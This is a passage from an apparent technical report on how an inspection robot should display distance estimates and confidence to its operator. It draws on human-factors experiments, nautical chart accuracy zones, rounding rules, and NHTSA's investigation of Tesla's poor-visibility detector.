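In the first email, the red light may have discouraged people from choosing the correct reply. In the second, two yellow lights suggested that both replies were worth checking, while the decimals made the wrong one look better. People shown decimals also did better on one email that the system had ranked correctly, and Markus and colleagues could not explain why. Neither format was reliably better, and the two groups rated the work as about equally demanding.

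For the robot, this suggests placing a category boundary where the operator's decision changes. If the operator turns at 80% but "medium" runs from 60% to 90%, the same word covers readings that call for opposite actions.

Colour is good at showing order. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, compared 11 visual variables, such as size, transparency, sharpness and flashing rate. They drew each variable at three levels over a picture of a road, and 46 people sorted the levels by urgency. A score of 1 meant everyone used the same order, and 0.5 meant no shared order. Hue scored highest, at 0.96 for warnings about steering and 0.99 for warnings about braking and acceleration. Participants also liked it most, rating it about 80 out of 100.

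Some of the other variables had effects in an unexpected direction. On maps, a blurred symbol suggests uncertain data, but these participants tended to rank sharper graphics as more urgent. If the robot's screen blurred an obstacle's outline to show that the distance estimate was uncertain, the operator might think the obstacle was less urgent.

Kunze and colleagues asked about urgency because people in their pilot studies had struggled with the ideas of system uncertainty and reliability. This makes their result weaker evidence about confidence displays. A red obstacle may be urgent because it is near or because its distance is doubtful, and the operator would respond differently to each. Participants also saw all three levels side by side, whereas a driver would see one at a time. The study also did not test whether participants relied on the system appropriately.

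A machine can also express doubt through movement. Luo, Yu and colleagues tested this in virtual reality in *Uncertainty on Display* (2025). The 26 participants had to cross a street at night in front of a driverless car. In one version, a screen on the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" and a confidence of 90% or 20%. In the other, the car braked, sped up again and then stopped, with sharper changes when its confidence was low.

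People rated the percentage as clearer and more intuitive than the hesitant driving, and 19 of the 26 preferred it. Several took the hesitation for a system error or a change of mind. But the car with the percentage always braked smoothly, which may account for part of its higher ratings for safety and trust. Even when it showed 20%, people on average judged that car more confident than the hesitating one. Every car stopped in the end, so the study couldn't show whether people relied on the percentage when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong.

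Luo and colleagues had not explained the display beforehand, and four people said in interviews that they had thought the percentage was the car's battery level. An inspection robot also has a battery, so its operator could easily make the same mistake with an unlabeled "67%" in a corner of the screen.

Where the confidence appears may also affect reliance. Kunze and colleagues cite an experiment on military target identification by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in which participants relied on the system more appropriately when the display combined a target's identity with the system's reliability than when it separated them. The equivalent for the robot is to show the confidence with the distance, next to the obstacle.

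### Zones of confidence on nautical charts

Mariners have used graded spatial data for decades. Survey ships measured some parts of the seabed recently and thoroughly, and other parts long ago and sparsely, but a depth of 10 m looks the same on the chart either way. Zones of confidence, which grade the data behind each area, entered the specification for electronic charts in 1997, according to Johnson's *ZOCman Cometh*.

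The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets chart standards, lists the grades in its *Summary Report on a Survey by the Data Quality Working Group* (2012). The last column below applies the stated depth errors to a charted depth of 10 m.

| Zone | Position error | Depth error | Possible depth where the chart shows 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | 9.4 m |
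| A2 | 20 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | 8.8 m |
| B | 50 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | 8.8 m |
| C | 500 m | 2 m + 5% of depth | 7.5 m |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | Under 7.5 m |

Going by these errors alone, a ship that needs 8 m of water could cross a charted depth of 10 m in zone B but not in zone C. In zones B to D, the surveyors may also have missed a hazard, because they did not search the entire seabed. The grade has to cover both a typical error and the chance of a gross one, just as the robot's designer has to consider both ordinary noise and mismatches.

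IHO analysed 574 responses to its survey, most of them from mariners with more than ten years' experience. Of the 109 who said whether they used the zone diagram on their paper charts, 75% did, but 77% of the 193 who answered the same question about electronic charts did not use the zone display. IHO concluded that mariners objected to the digital version and not to the grades themselves.

That is plausible but not certain, because different people answered the two questions. Johnson says Australia was the only country printing the zones on paper charts when he wrote, so those 109 mariners may have been unusually familiar with them. The survey also relied on what people said they did. A later proposal, IHO's *New Publication*, gives roughly the same percentages but describes them as the shares of mariners who claimed to understand the indicators, while the two survey questions were about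 use.

In the electronic version, mariners have to switch on an extra layer to see the zones, and IHO's *New guide on accuracy of depth information in Electronic Navigational Charts* notes that some turn it off because it clutters the screen. Mariners also have to learn the symbols. Admiralty (2023), a British chart publisher, explains that the best data get six stars and the worst get two rather than one, because a single star could look like the symbol for a rock.

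The survey did test understanding of other markings by asking people to explain them. For a dotted danger line, 76% said they knew the meaning, but only 44% of those explained it correctly. Fewer people understood abbreviated data labels. For HORACC, the label for horizontal accuracy, 24% claimed to understand it and 57% of those explained it correctly, or about one mariner in seven overall. The IHO marked the answers strictly, but the gap between claimed and actual understanding still suggests that designers should not rely on operators' word that they understand a display.

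Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data* reports that the working group rejected the composite zones for the next chart standard. The group's principles included storing the components of the grade separately and using displays that could account for tides and the particular ship. In effect, this replaces a general grade with an answer about one vessel's limit, much as "67% chance of at least 3.8 m" replaces "confidence low".

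Mariners in the survey preferred a colour overlay they could call up when needed. This would reduce clutter, but people could also leave the overlay off. For the robot, a short confidence statement should stay on screen beside the distance, and the operator can call up a coloured map of the whole scene.

### Whether to name the cause

The robot could add "low light" to its report. The operator would then know to switch on a lamp, and would expect the warning to stop when the robot leaves the duct. If the lamp reduced the error to its level in good light and the camera still read 4.0 m, the chance of having room to turn would rise from 67% to 98%. An operator who sees only "67%" might instead back away or repeat the measurement in the same low light.

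An operator who sees the warning "low light" may wrongly assume that low light is the only source of error. Turning on the lamp clears the warning and the next reading seems reliable, but a wet wall may now be reflecting the lamp into the lens. Dirt on the lens or a shifted camera would also still cause errors.

No published experiment seems to compare a confidence figure alone with the same figure and a physical cause. The nearest evidence comes from Villavicencio and colleagues, who varied how precisely a display showed where a language model's answer was uncertain. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before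 deciding.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | No clear change | 62% |
| Each step | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Individual words | 73% | No clear change | 65% |

Scores for each step led people to check outside sources less often, and word shading led them to agree with the model more. Neither made their answers more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who saw the step scores felt able to judge the answer without further checks. If naming a cause has the same effect, an operator who reads "low light" may not look for anything else. But the study changed both the graphic and the method of calculating uncertainty with each level of detail, so those changes could also explain the results. The comparison is also limited because an operator can remove the problem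 of darkness in a tunnel, unlike a doubtful step in a medical argument.

On balance, the report should name a condition if the operator can change it and tests have shown that the change helps. The wording should describe the condition without presenting it as a full explanation. "Measured in low light; try the lamp" allows for other faults, whereas "uncertain because of low light" does not. The condition should appear with the figure, since "low light" alone could mean a 67% or a 20% chance of having room.

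### Rules for rounding, speech and time pressure

No experiment described here tested how much to round a distance or a confidence. Markus and colleagues compared decimals with traffic lights, but they didn't compare 0.57 with 0.6 or 57%, so most of the rules below rest on arithmetic or judgement.

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Show distances to one decimal place | Judgement |
| Round safe-side bounds and chances of clearing a limit down | Arithmetic |
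| Show percentages no more finely than the test data support | Arithmetic |
| Never show 0% or 100% | Arithmetic and judgement |
| Put the figures on a screen even if a voice also gives them | Road-salting experiment |
| Have the voice give one distance | Judgement |
| When time is short, show the answer for one agreed limit | Judgement |

When the spread is 0.46 m, the second decimal in "4.03 m" is not useful to the operator. The first is worth keeping, because rounding to the nearest half metre would turn a reading of 3.76 m, which is too short for the turn, into 4.0 m. One decimal also lets the operator follow small changes as the robot creeps forward. Successive readings often share the same error, so the change between them can be more accurate than either reading.

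Ordinary rounding can hide a shortfall. Suppose the camera reads 3.93 m in good light, where the spread is 0.1 m. The 95% safe-side bound is 3.77 m, which rounds to 3.8 m and appears to be just enough. Rounding down gives 3.7 m, and the operator stops. The robot's bound of 3.25 m in low light likewise becomes 3.2 m, and its interval becomes 3.2 to 4.8 m.

The number of test readings limits how precisely the screen should show a percentage. With 199 readings in a lighting band, a figure near 67% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the screen should round it to the nearest 5% and show 65%. Whole percentages make sense near the top of the scale, where the standard error is smaller and each point matters more. There, 98% means two collisions in 100 turns and 95% means five. If all 199 readings had left enough room, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so the screen should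 show "over 98%", not "100%".

Some operators may ask for certainty. A few of Luo and colleagues' participants said they would not cross until the car showed 100%. A designer can explain in training why that figure never appears.

The designer can also write "65 times out of 100" instead of "65%". According to Markus and colleagues, the evidence that people understand frequencies better than percentages is inconclusive. But the longer form makes it easier to add which cases the figure covers, as in "65 times out of 100 in light like this", so it suits an assistant's written reply better than a small label.

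Operators under time pressure are better served by a display that requires no arithmetic. One participant in Luo and colleagues' study said, "All I need to know is whether I can cross." The operator and designer can agree beforehand on the distance needed and the confidence required, and the screen can then show "Room to turn" or "Room not confirmed". "Room not confirmed" is better than "No room", which would be false most of the time when the chance of enough room is 67%. Colour can help the operator notice the message, but the words should stay for anyone who can't distinguish the colours.

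Following these rules, the robot's ordinary low-light display would have four short lines, with the first in the largest type:

- Room to turn (3.8 m): 65% chance
- At least 3.2 m (95% sure)
- Camera reads 4.0 m
- Measured in low light; try the lamp

If the operator has only a second or two, the first line changes to "Room to turn not confirmed" and the other three lines disappear. The voice can say, "Room to turn not confirmed. At least 3.2 metres," and the operator can still see the full figures by pressing one key.

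## What operators do when confidence is shown

An operator who sees "Room to turn (3.8 m): 65% chance" may still turn out of habit. Several experiments have compared people who see a system's confidence with people who don't. In most of them, people who saw it relied on the system more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but this did not always improve their decisions.

### Drivers in fog

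Fog limits a car's sensors somewhat as darkness limits the robot's camera. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, tested 34 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes. Visibility varied with the fog, from about 90 m to 1,000 m. One group had an extra display showing an animated heart and a number that rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. All the drivers also did a visual search task on a tablet. The car drove without fault until the end, when it met a stopped vehicle in thick fog and the driver had seven seconds to take over.

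Both groups could see the fog, but only the drivers with the heart display reported less trust in the car as visibility fell. When thick fog closed in before the takeover, the share of time they spent looking at the tablet fell by 22 percentage points, while the other group's attention hardly shifted. Both groups then took over about equally fast, but the drivers with the display did it more safely. At their closest, they were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply.

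The drivers without the display did not adjust, although they could see the fog and the researchers had warned everyone that automated driving can fail. They may have been absorbed in the tablet, or not have known that fog affects a car's sensors. This matters for the robot because a designer might assume that operators need no display when they can see for themselves that a duct is dark.

Drivers who had the display reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks, even when the air was clear, because they kept checking the number. They spent about 12% of their time looking at it in the period before the takeover. Kunze and colleagues also cite research in which people who monitored an uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes in it. The robot's operator has to look at the distance anyway, so a confidence figure beside it should require fewer extra glances, though the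 experiment didn't test that.

Each driver experienced only one failure, and the displayed heart rate wasn't a probability. The experiment therefore shows that drivers' trust followed the display, but not that their trust matched the car's actual chance of failing. All the drivers also drove through the fog levels in the same order.

### Pilots and a faulty scout

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a study of 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect ice on the aircraft and deal with it. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall. The other half saw its confidence, which changed during the flight. The pilots who saw the confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it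 didn't work. They also estimated the network's accuracy more precisely.

The benefit came with some under-reliance. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, many of these pilots said they disagreed with the system whenever its confidence was low, although some of its low-confidence advice was right.

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested a robot that reported its confidence in words. They analysed data from 140 people who played an online game in which the robot scouted buildings and declared each one safe or dangerous. The player chose whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and restarted the mission.

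One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so about one report in six was wrong. Some players received only the robot's verdict, while others also received its confidence, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment". The confidence fell when the camera missed a danger and the robot's other sensors contradicted the camera.

| Robot and measure | Verdict only | Verdict with confidence |
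|---|---|---|
| Faulty robot, correct decisions | 72% | 92% |
| Faulty robot, successful missions | 52% | 97% |
| Faulty robot, reports followed | 74% | 85% |
| Perfect robot, correct decisions | 93% | 88% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The share of reports followed also reflects only a small part of the improvement. If one report in six was wrong for both groups, the figures imply that people who heard only verdicts from the faulty robot accepted about 78% of its correct reports and rejected about 43% of its wrong ones. People who were also given its confidence accepted about 96% of the correct reports and rejected about 72% of the wrong ones. Over-reliance and under-reliance both fell, but these changes have opposite effects on the share of reports followed, so that share changed much less.

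Players who heard the robot's confidence level trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the perfect one, rating their trust at 6.15 and 6.18 out of 7. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot because knowing its confidence level made it more useful.

A third group heard what each sensor had detected instead of a confidence percentage. With the faulty robot, 87% of their decisions were correct, which was not significantly different from the 92% in the group given a confidence percentage. But only the sensor reports could have revealed that the camera was broken, which would matter to anyone who had to repair it.

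### Accurate confidence without better decisions

In other experiments, people used the confidence but did no better overall. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to judge whether people in an American census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and made their own prediction, then decided whether to keep it or use a model's. A correct final answer earned them 5 cents and a wrong one cost them 2.

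Half the workers saw how many times out of 10 the model's prediction was correct for similar people. The researchers checked that these figures matched the model's real accuracy. Workers who saw them used the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Below that, the figures made little difference, although workers who saw them seemed to trust the model slightly less when its confidence was under 60%. Workers who didn't see the figures relied on the model about equally at every confidence level.

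The same pattern appeared among workers who had to hand the decision over without seeing the model's prediction, so people will act on a confidence figure even when they can't judge the answer. But the final predictions were no more accurate with the figures than without. In a follow-up with nine people, the researchers replaced the confidence figure with a chart of how each fact had influenced the prediction. The chart had no clear effect on when people relied on the model.

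*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a similar result from a military planning task. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles after an automated aid recommended one. The aid was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also labelled its recommendations "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The researchers explained that these labels meant a 60% and 90% chance of being right, which exactly matched the aid's accuracy in the experiment.

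| Students' decisions | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence shown, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| Confidence shown, "somewhat" | 87% | 74% |
| Confidence shown, "highly" | 91% | 64% |

Students who saw the confidence accepted more advice when confidence was high, and decided more slowly and rejected more advice when it was low. High confidence helped them accept good advice but also made them miss more of the errors. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and these students were no better at telling good advice from bad than students who saw no confidence.

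### Why the results differ

The accuracy of the confidence figures doesn't explain the difference, because they were accurate in both experiments that found no benefit. In the scouting game, Wang and colleagues used the robot's own calculated probability and didn't report whether the robot was right 78% of the time when its confidence was 78%. The figure helped because it fell when the robot was wrong. Players learned the truth after entering each building, so they could work out how low the confidence had to be before they should distrust the robot.

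The tasks differed more in what people could do about a low figure.

| Task | People's own information | Useful response to low confidence | Better results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in fog | View of the road | Watch the road | Yes |
| Flying in ice | How the aircraft responded | Try the opposite response | Yes |
| Faulty scout | Almost none before going in | Put on protective gear | Yes |
| Predicting income | The same facts as the model | None, since their own guesses were worse | No |
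| Choosing a vehicle | All the facts needed | Check the advice, which they could do anyway | No |

In the income task, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model was also more accurate at every level of confidence, though by less when its confidence was low. The task had only two possible answers, so whenever a worker and the model disagreed, one of them was right. The average worker would therefore have done best by always using the model's answer, and no confidence figure could have improved on that. Zhang and colleagues explain that the cases that were hard for people tended to be hard for the model too. They expect confidence to help more when a person has information the model lacks.

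A confidence figure had little room to help the students choosing vehicles, who already knew a lot themselves. In practice missions without the aid, they had chosen correctly 82 to 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the aid. They also had time to check, using about 11 of the 25 seconds allowed for each mission. The rates in the table imply that students who saw the confidence were right about 82% of the time when it was low, no better than they had done alone. When it was high, they were right about 88% of the time, just under the 90% they would have achieved by always accepting the aid's answer.

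An operator with two seconds to decide can't check the advice, so the confidence figure could matter more. The stakes also affect whether a low figure is useful. In the income task, accepting a wrong prediction was no worse than rejecting a right one, and the model's confidence never fell below 50%. A low figure could give workers a reason to be careful, but it never meant that the model was probably wrong. For the robot's operator, a collision is usually much worse than a missed turn. An operator who needs an 80% chance of having room would proceed at the illustrative 98% in good light but not at the 69% in near darkness, even if they can't check.

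Like the income workers, the robot's operator is likely to be wrong when the AI is, because in the dark duct the operator's view comes from the same camera as the distance estimate. Judging the gap by eye is therefore a poor response to low confidence. Turning on a lamp or backing up is better because, like putting on the gear in the scouting game, it doesn't require knowing whether the report is right.

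These differences don't account for every result. The 2024 study cites two experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. Showing an aid's certainty as a rating, odds or a percentage made no difference to how well people used the aid. But the 2024 study also cites experiments in which alarms with three levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", led to better decisions than alarms with two. In the recent study by Villavicencio and colleagues, described earlier, uncertainty scores brought no improvement on medical questions, although people could check sources before they answered.

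### When the displayed confidence is wrong

None of these experiments compared deliberately false confidence figures with accurate ones. They do show that people respond to the figure, so an inflated one would probably lead operators to rely more on estimates they should rely on less.

The 2024 study allows a rough estimate of the effect. In each half of the experiment, students saw 50 low-confidence recommendations, 30 right and 20 wrong. If the aid had mistakenly labelled all 50 "highly confident", and the students had responded as they did to genuine high confidence, the rates in the table imply that they would have accepted about 7 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 5, and rejected about 3 of the 30 right ones instead of 4. Their overall accuracy would hardly have changed, but they would have accepted more wrong recommendations, which is the mistake that leads to collisions.

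That estimate is for people who could check the advice. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* covers a more urgent task, in which 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's status, and nine had a display of commands. Pilots handled the ice better with accurate information from either display. With inaccurate information, they did worse than pilots who had no aid, especially if they had the command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar.

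The experiment tested wrong advice, not wrong confidence in the advice, but it is relevant to the robot's simplest display, "Room to turn," which is close to a command. If the calculation behind that message is overconfident, an operator in a hurry sees no distance or percentage that might raise a doubt.

Operators may learn to discount an inflated figure, but how quickly depends on the size of the error. If the screen shows 95% in the dark duct when the true chance is the illustrative 69%, an operator who turns each time has about a two in three chance of hitting something within three turns, and will soon stop believing the display. That distrust could spread to the lit hall, where the figures may be accurate. A smaller error is much harder to notice. If the screen shows 98% and the true chance is 95%, the operator has a 36% chance of making 20 turns without a collision.

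Operators may never discover that a confidence figure is too low. Suppose the screen shows 69% in the lit hall, where the true chance is 98%. An operator who needs 80% won't turn, so won't discover that there was room. In the income and vehicle tasks, people learned after every decision whether the advice had been right, even when they had rejected it. An operator in a tunnel would learn this only if someone measured the gap afterwards.

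### Telling operators about limits in advance

A designer could tell operators before the shift that the camera is less accurate in the dark, instead of attaching a confidence to every report. Operators wouldn't have to glance at a display, and they could prepare by fitting a better lamp. But they would have to remember the warning, notice when it applied and guess how much accuracy the camera lost in the dark.

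In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK different information about an AI system that assessed pictures of skin lesions for signs of melanoma. One group received a basic introduction with no examples. Three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a great deal. Everyone then rated 15 cases for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy.

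The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the system's real performance. After they adjusted for differences between participants, the group that had learned about distorted pictures differed from the group with the basic introduction on three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. General trust in the system did not differ between the groups. Ventura and colleagues call the effect on case ratings reliable in their summary but inconsistent in their discussion, and "inconsistent" fits the results better.

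The warning may not have caused the effect, because the group that received it had also seen examples, while the group with the basic introduction had not. The fairest comparison is with the people who saw the same kinds of example without the warning, and those two groups did not differ significantly.

Participants saw one of five sets of pictures. The set they saw explained about a third of the variation in how far their case ratings were from the system's real performance, compared with about 3% for what they had learned in advance. Much of that third probably arises because the system's measured performance differed between sets, so the same rating could be close to it in one set and far from it in another. Ventura and colleagues take the result as a sign that people noticed how well the system was doing, but the set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

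This experiment can't show whether advance notice works better than case-by-case confidence, because every group saw a reliability score with each picture. It also measured ratings, not whether anyone acted on a prediction.

McGuirl and Sarter's experiment comes closer to a direct comparison. Pilots who saw the system's confidence change did better than those who knew its overall reliability in advance. But pilots can't learn where a system fails from an overall figure. An operator who knew that the camera was right 98% of the time in the hall and 69% in the duct would have much more information for deciding when to rely on it.

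The 2024 study describes an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023) that used roughly that kind of notice, telling people before each block of trials how reliable an aid was. People rejected more correct advice in the low-reliability blocks and accepted more wrong advice in the high-reliability ones. This suggests that a notice at the entrance to the duct would make the robot's operator more cautious about every reading inside. It wouldn't help them tell a good reading of a pipe from a bad reading of wet concrete.

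Advance notice has another weakness with cameras, which often brighten dark pictures automatically. An operator who knows that the camera is unreliable in the dark may therefore not realise how dark the duct is. The robot's software can detect the darkness from the exposure time.

Operators still benefit from being warned about faults that the confidence figure doesn't account for, such as a dirty lens, and training is the place to explain them.

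### Three days with an uncertainty display

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show what people do once a display is familiar. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) followed 50 people in the United States for three days. Each morning and evening, the participants watched an eight-minute video of a drive through a German city and imagined that they were passengers in an automated car.

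Coloured shapes in the videos marked the vehicles, pedestrians and signs that the software had detected, and icons showed whether it expected pedestrians to cross. The display had no confidence percentages. People saw the software's uncertainty mainly through its mistakes, such as colouring the wrong area or misplacing an icon.

Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. People also found the car more predictable and felt safer. But the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that uncertainty displays build the right kind of trust.

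The software was the same on all three days, so calibrated trust should have stayed about level. Trust rose from 3.43 to 3.92, so people may have trusted the car too little at first or too much by the third day. Jansen and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with how often the software was right, so the results don't show which.

The display may not have caused the rise either, because the experiment had no group without it. People may have grown more comfortable because they had watched several drives end safely. They also had no way to take control, so the experiment couldn't measure reliance. It would have shown better calibration only if trust had fallen during drives where the software did badly and risen during those where it did well.

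Jansen and colleagues also review earlier work in which uncertainty displays had mixed effects on trust. In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2013), bars showing an automated car's reliability lowered drivers' trust. Kunze and colleagues note that in the same experiment, drivers with the bars took over faster than those without, although they had spent longer looking away from the road. Lower trust was compatible with safer behaviour, and a designer who aimed only to increase trust might have rejected a useful display.

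### How far the evidence applies to a dark tunnel

The evidence for the robot has to come from other tasks, because none of the experiments described here gave people a distance in metres with a confidence that depended on the lighting and then recorded whether they acted on it.

The most dependable finding is that people notice a confidence display and adjust to it. Drivers, students and online workers all did so, with displays as different as a beating heart and a number out of 10. There is no obvious reason the robot's operator would differ. The fog experiment also showed that a display can change behaviour even when people can already see the cause of the problem.

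The size of the benefit is much harder to predict. It was large when the response to a low confidence figure was easy and safe, which is encouraging for an operator who can switch on a lamp or back up. But an improvement close to the scouting game's, from 72% to 92%, is not a reasonable expectation, because a single fault caused all the errors in that game and the robot's other sensors could often detect it. When a stereo camera mistakes one pipe bracket for another, the system may have no other data that reveals the error.

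Distance also makes the operator's task more complicated. In the scouting, income and vehicle tasks, people received one piece of advice and could accept or reject it. The robot's operator has to compare a distance reading with the room the turn needs, then decide whether the confidence is high enough. Some operators may skip the second step, and an experiment with yes-or-no advice wouldn't reveal that mistake.

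Most of the participants were students, online workers or volunteers, and nobody could damage real equipment. The instructor pilots are the best evidence that experienced professionals also benefit, but they rejected all low-confidence advice, which would hold up work in a tunnel. An operator who did the same in the dark duct might never finish the job, and could come under pressure to ignore the confidence figure altogether.

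The tasks also differ in how often the confidence changes. In the income and vehicle tasks, it changed unpredictably from one decision to the next, which gave people a reason to keep looking at it. A confidence that depends mainly on lighting may stay at 65% throughout a 20-minute inspection in the duct, and the operator may stop reading it long before the robot comes out into the light.

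## Updating, warning and declining to answer

To show the right confidence during a shift, the robot's software has to work out the lighting band from the camera's signals. It also has to detect conditions that fit no band, because figures measured in clean air may not apply in dust.

### Detecting a change in conditions

Exposure and gain are the easiest signals to obtain, since the software only has to read settings that the camera already adjusts. An exposure at the 30 ms limit with the gain near its maximum means the scene is dark. A backlit obstacle can be dark even when the exposure is short, so the software should also check the brightness of the obstacle's own pixels.

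The software can measure image noise by subtracting one frame from the next while the robot stands still. Nothing in the scene has moved, so the difference is noise, with a standard deviation √2 times that of the noise in a single frame. Many cameras smooth their images first, which hides the noise without restoring the detail that stereo matching needs.

Glare pushes pixels near the lamp to the highest value the camera can record, and stray light in the lens turns black areas grey. Fog and dust also turn black areas grey, but they may hardly change the exposure, so a detector that reads only exposure can miss them.

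A second sensor tests the distance more directly than these signals, which describe the picture. Suppose the robot also carries a laser rangefinder with an illustrative spread of 0.02 m. In good light, where the camera's spread is 0.1 m, the two should differ by 0.3 m or more only about once in 300 readings, so a gap that large suggests a fault. In low light, where the camera's corrected spread is 0.46 m, they would differ by that much about half the time. The limit for disagreement therefore has to change with the band. Disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong, since the laser may have missed a thin cable and measured the distance to the wall behind it.

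The robot's wheels provide another check. If the robot rolls forward 0.5 m, the reported distance should fall by 0.5 m. This can expose a one-off error but not a constant bias, because a camera that reads 0.3 m too long before the move may still read 0.3 m too long afterwards. A painted target at a known distance from the duct's entrance would reveal the bias.

### When the detector fails

Suppose the detector mistakes a dark reading for a lit one because the robot's lamp has brightened the wall beside the obstacle. The software looks up the figure for the lit hall and shows a 98% chance that the robot has room to turn, when the true chance is 67%. Nothing on the screen gives the operator a reason to doubt that figure.

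The fault is hard to see in overall accuracy when few readings are taken in the dark. Suppose a job has 80 readings in the lit hall and 20 in the dark duct, and the detector misses one dark reading in ten. The screen then shows 98% for 82 readings, and the robot has room in about 97% of them. An evaluator would need more than a thousand readings to notice the difference. If the next job has 20 readings in the light and 80 in the dark, the screen shows 98% for 28 readings, and the robot has room in only 89% of them.

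An evaluator can allow for such mistakes by sorting the calibration readings by the band the software assigned rather than the band the light meter indicated. Duct readings that the software labels "lit hall" then lower the hall's figure, as they should. This works only if the mistakes are about as common in service as in the tests, as calibration usually assumes.

The software needs limits on the conditions in which it reports a confidence. It can store the ranges of exposure, gain, noise, contrast and missing depth that occurred during calibration, and treat any distance estimate made outside those ranges as having no measured confidence. It should do the same if the camera stops reporting its gain, instead of keeping the last confidence band.

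### The investigation of Tesla's visibility detector

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility since October 2024.

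NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage on 18 March, lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency reviewed Tesla's replies and found more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

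The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it the following June and began developing an update to the detector the day after reporting it. Tesla later concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them.

The public statements about the case have different standing.

| Statement | Standing |
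|---|---|
| In the crashes reviewed, FSD missed the poor visibility or alerted the driver too late | The agency's finding about those crashes |
| The detector fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers appropriately | The agency's concern, which it calls an "alleged defect" |
| The update may have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's estimate |
| Gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes | The agency's belief, based on limitations Tesla described |
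| A method called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare | Tesla's claim, for which the agency has requested test results |

The second stage, an engineering analysis, covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and adds six incidents that may be related. NHTSA extended its concern to the updated detector when it opened the analysis, but said it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that failures occurred both before and after software updates, a stronger claim than the agency's summary supports. It is also impossible to calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes, because the summaries don't include how often the detector warned drivers in time.

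NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for much of the missing information. It requests counts of the detector's correct and incorrect results, the confidence value that triggers each alert, and the time from when fog or glare first appears until the system detects it and until it issues the alert. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

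According to the letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. The agency asks Tesla whether public statements imply more capability than FSD has. In one of them, a post, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

The letter also includes a question about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Its contents aren't public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* rightly cautions that the title proves nothing. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's reason for switching radar off: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). His argument is about the accuracy of the combined estimate. Even if radar made that estimate slightly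 worse on clear days, it could still help show when the cameras had failed, though its own errors would cause some false alarms.

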